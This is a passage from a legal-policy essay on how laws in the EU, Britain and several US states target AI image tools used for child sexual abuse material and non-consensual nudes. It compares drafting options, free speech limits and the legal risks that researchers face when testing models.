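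The law is still on hold because of xAI's First Amendment challenge. Courts often pause a law while they consider whether it is valid, so the pause does not mean xAI has won.

**The European Union.** The AI Act's original list of prohibited practices did not mention nudification tools. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add systems that generate CSAM or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under that agreement, a company may not put a system on the market if it is intended to generate such material or lacks reasonable measures to prevent it, and people may not use a system to make such material. The compliance deadline was 2 December 2026, so regulators have had almost no time to enforce the ban.

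A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if the company is small. Regulators do not have to prove intent, but they consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when they set the fine. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Its exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited practices.

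These fines are not criminal penalties, which partly explains why IWF (2026) was still urging the EU to act in October. The European Parliament voted in 2025 to criminalise AI systems designed for child sexual abuse, as part of a revision of the EU's directive on that subject. The revised directive would require each member state to create the offence in its own law.

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who is investigating OpenAI, called for legislation against companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity". According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, the proposal includes heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship, in which an outsider supervises how a company obeys the law. The legislature would have to pass the proposal for it to become law.

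A chatbot can't intend to help with a crime, so if the law uses the word "participate", legislators would have to decide whose state of mind matters. If the company were liable whenever its chatbot gave a criminal useful information, it could be guilty even though nobody there knew about the criminal. If prosecutors had to prove that an employee intended to help, the new law would add little except larger penalties, because Florida can already prosecute people for aiding a crime. A middle course would be to punish companies that knew about a serious danger and failed to act. Legislators would also have to decide whether reasonable precautions are a defence.

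### Three drafting choices and one image model

The wording of these laws matters most for general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains an image model that people use for advertisements, medical diagrams and paintings of nude adults. The model has learned what children look like and what nudity looks like, so it may be able to combine the two even if its training data contained no CSAM. The company's liability could depend on whether the legislature bans tools made for the crime, bans tools that can be used for it, or punishes companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

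| What the law prohibits | The model with good safeguards | The same model with none | A copy that somebody has retrained to make CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool made or adapted for the crime | Lawful | Probably lawful, unless other evidence shows a criminal purpose | Unlawful for whoever retrained it |
| A tool that can be used for the crime | Unlawful if any illegal request can succeed | Unlawful | Unlawful, and the original may be too |
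| Failure to take reasonable steps | Lawful | Unlawful | Depends on whether the company could have made retraining harder |

The first wording, which Britain chose, is the easiest to defend in criminal law because it punishes people who have a criminal purpose or knowingly handle something with no other use. It would cover the seller of a specialised add-on, even if police never found his customers. It would probably not cover xAI, because Grok has many lawful uses and there is no public evidence that anybody designed it for CSAM. If a cautious offender avoided mentioning the purpose of his tool, prosecutors would need other evidence, such as his training data, his messages to customers or, as in the AlienChat case, his instructions to the model.

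US copyright law has a version of this wording that is harder to avoid. Under section 1201 of Title 17, a company may not sell a device for breaking copy protection if it designed the device primarily for that purpose, if it markets the device for that purpose, or if the device has little other commercial use. A similar test could catch a tool that its maker calls a photo editor but that customers use almost entirely for nudification.

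The second wording gives the most protection in theory. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, came close to asking for it when she said that technology companies must "build tools which cannot be abused this way". That is a reasonable goal for engineers, but a crime defined this way would cover nearly every capable image model, along with older editing software that a patient person could use to make the same picture.

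The 99%-accurate filter imagined earlier would let through one criminal request for every million it checked. If that request fell under a law with Minnesota's proposed maximum penalty of $500,000 per use, the company could owe a penalty that works out to 50 cents per request checked, more than many services charge for a picture. A court might impose much less, but a company could reasonably decide to stop producing pictures of people.

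The third wording fits hosted services best. xAI can refuse a request, check the finished picture and suspend the user, and a court can compare what it did with what its competitors did. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office argued for prevention in a letter that many other states joined. Attorney General Dave Sunday said, "You shouldn’t wait for a car crash to put up guardrails." In an IWF poll, 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design (IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026)). The result suggests support for regulation, but respondents probably weren't choosing between negligence and strict liability.

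Britain already has offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud. A large company can be guilty if an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. An equivalent AI offence would go further, because xAI does not choose its users in the way a company chooses employees and agents, and they make pictures for themselves rather than on its behalf. The offence would be easier to justify if it applied only to companies, carried fines instead of prison, and specified the required precautions in advance.

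For a model that people download, reasonable steps mostly have to come before release, such as filtering the training data and testing the finished model. If someone later retrains the model on illegal images, it would be unfair to treat the developer's failure to stop him like xAI's failure to switch off a feature. A legislature could still require developers to take precautions that were practical at release.

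These options can also be combined, as in the EU's ban, which covers both systems built for the purpose and systems without reasonable safeguards. The rule on purpose-built systems can support prison sentences for individuals because it depends on purpose, while the rule on safeguards is better suited to fines, since the people responsible may have been careless without wanting any of the images.

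### Free speech

Opponents of tool laws argue that these laws suppress lawful expression along with abuse. For example, a ban without an exception for consent would prevent an actress from agreeing to a digital nude scene. Legislators could add that exception. Software can't detect consent, but the usual reply is that the provider can ask for proof. US law already requires producers of sexually explicit films to check their performers' ages and keep records, and a company that sells realistic fake nudes could probably do something similar. Such checks would inconvenience lawful users and create sensitive records that someone might steal.

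In the United States, the Constitution also limits which tools a legislature can ban. Under *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, some sexual images of children who do not exist are protected speech unless they are obscene. An American law copied from the British offence could therefore be too broad if it covered tools for making protected images. The Seventh Circuit's ruling in Anderegg's favour raises another difficulty, because it would be odd to let someone keep an obscene image at home but imprison them for keeping the program that made it.

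A ban on selling such tools would be easier to defend constitutionally. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to distribute it. Lawmakers could also limit an offence to tools that alter photographs of real children, since the resulting images are less likely to be protected speech.

Some developers argue that software is itself speech. American courts have partly accepted this, but they still allow some bans on software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech, but found that the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A state could defend a ban on nudification tools in the same way, although image models, unlike the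 DVD program, produce new pictures rather than copies, and those pictures may be protected expression. The American position is therefore uncertain, and the Minnesota case may help settle it.

### Open research

Researchers worry about both testing models and publishing them. Providers need to know whether their safeguards work, but trying to produce child sexual abuse material is legally risky even for someone who wants to prevent it. American federal law has had no express exception for authorised testing like Britain's. A company might therefore avoid the tests that would reveal a problem, and then truthfully say that it had no evidence of one. A law that punishes failure to prevent abuse would make this conflict worse unless it also gave testers a legally safe way to work.

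Letting everyone test freely would be a poor solution, because an offender could claim to be a researcher. Authorisation is better, but ministers might favour large companies over university laboratories, which are more likely to publish embarrassing results. Some useful research doesn't require making or viewing illegal images. In 2023 researchers at Stanford searched a huge public collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion for known CSAM. They compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known illegal images, and a Canadian child-protection organisation confirmed more than 1,000 matches. Such work can help developers clean their training data, but it can't show what a finished model will produce.

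The objection about publishing is strongest against a law that bans any tool that could be misused. University researchers often release models so that others can check their results or build on them, and they have little money to defend a prosecution over what a stranger does later. An offence limited to tools made or adapted for CSAM would not cover most of them. Careless developers would also escape liability unless another law required safeguards before release.

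A law aimed at AI tools can make new models harder to find by punishing people who sell specialised versions and giving the websites that host them a reason to take them down. But even a well-drafted law can't recall models that people have already downloaded, so police would still have to look for those who kept copies, with the same difficulties they have now.
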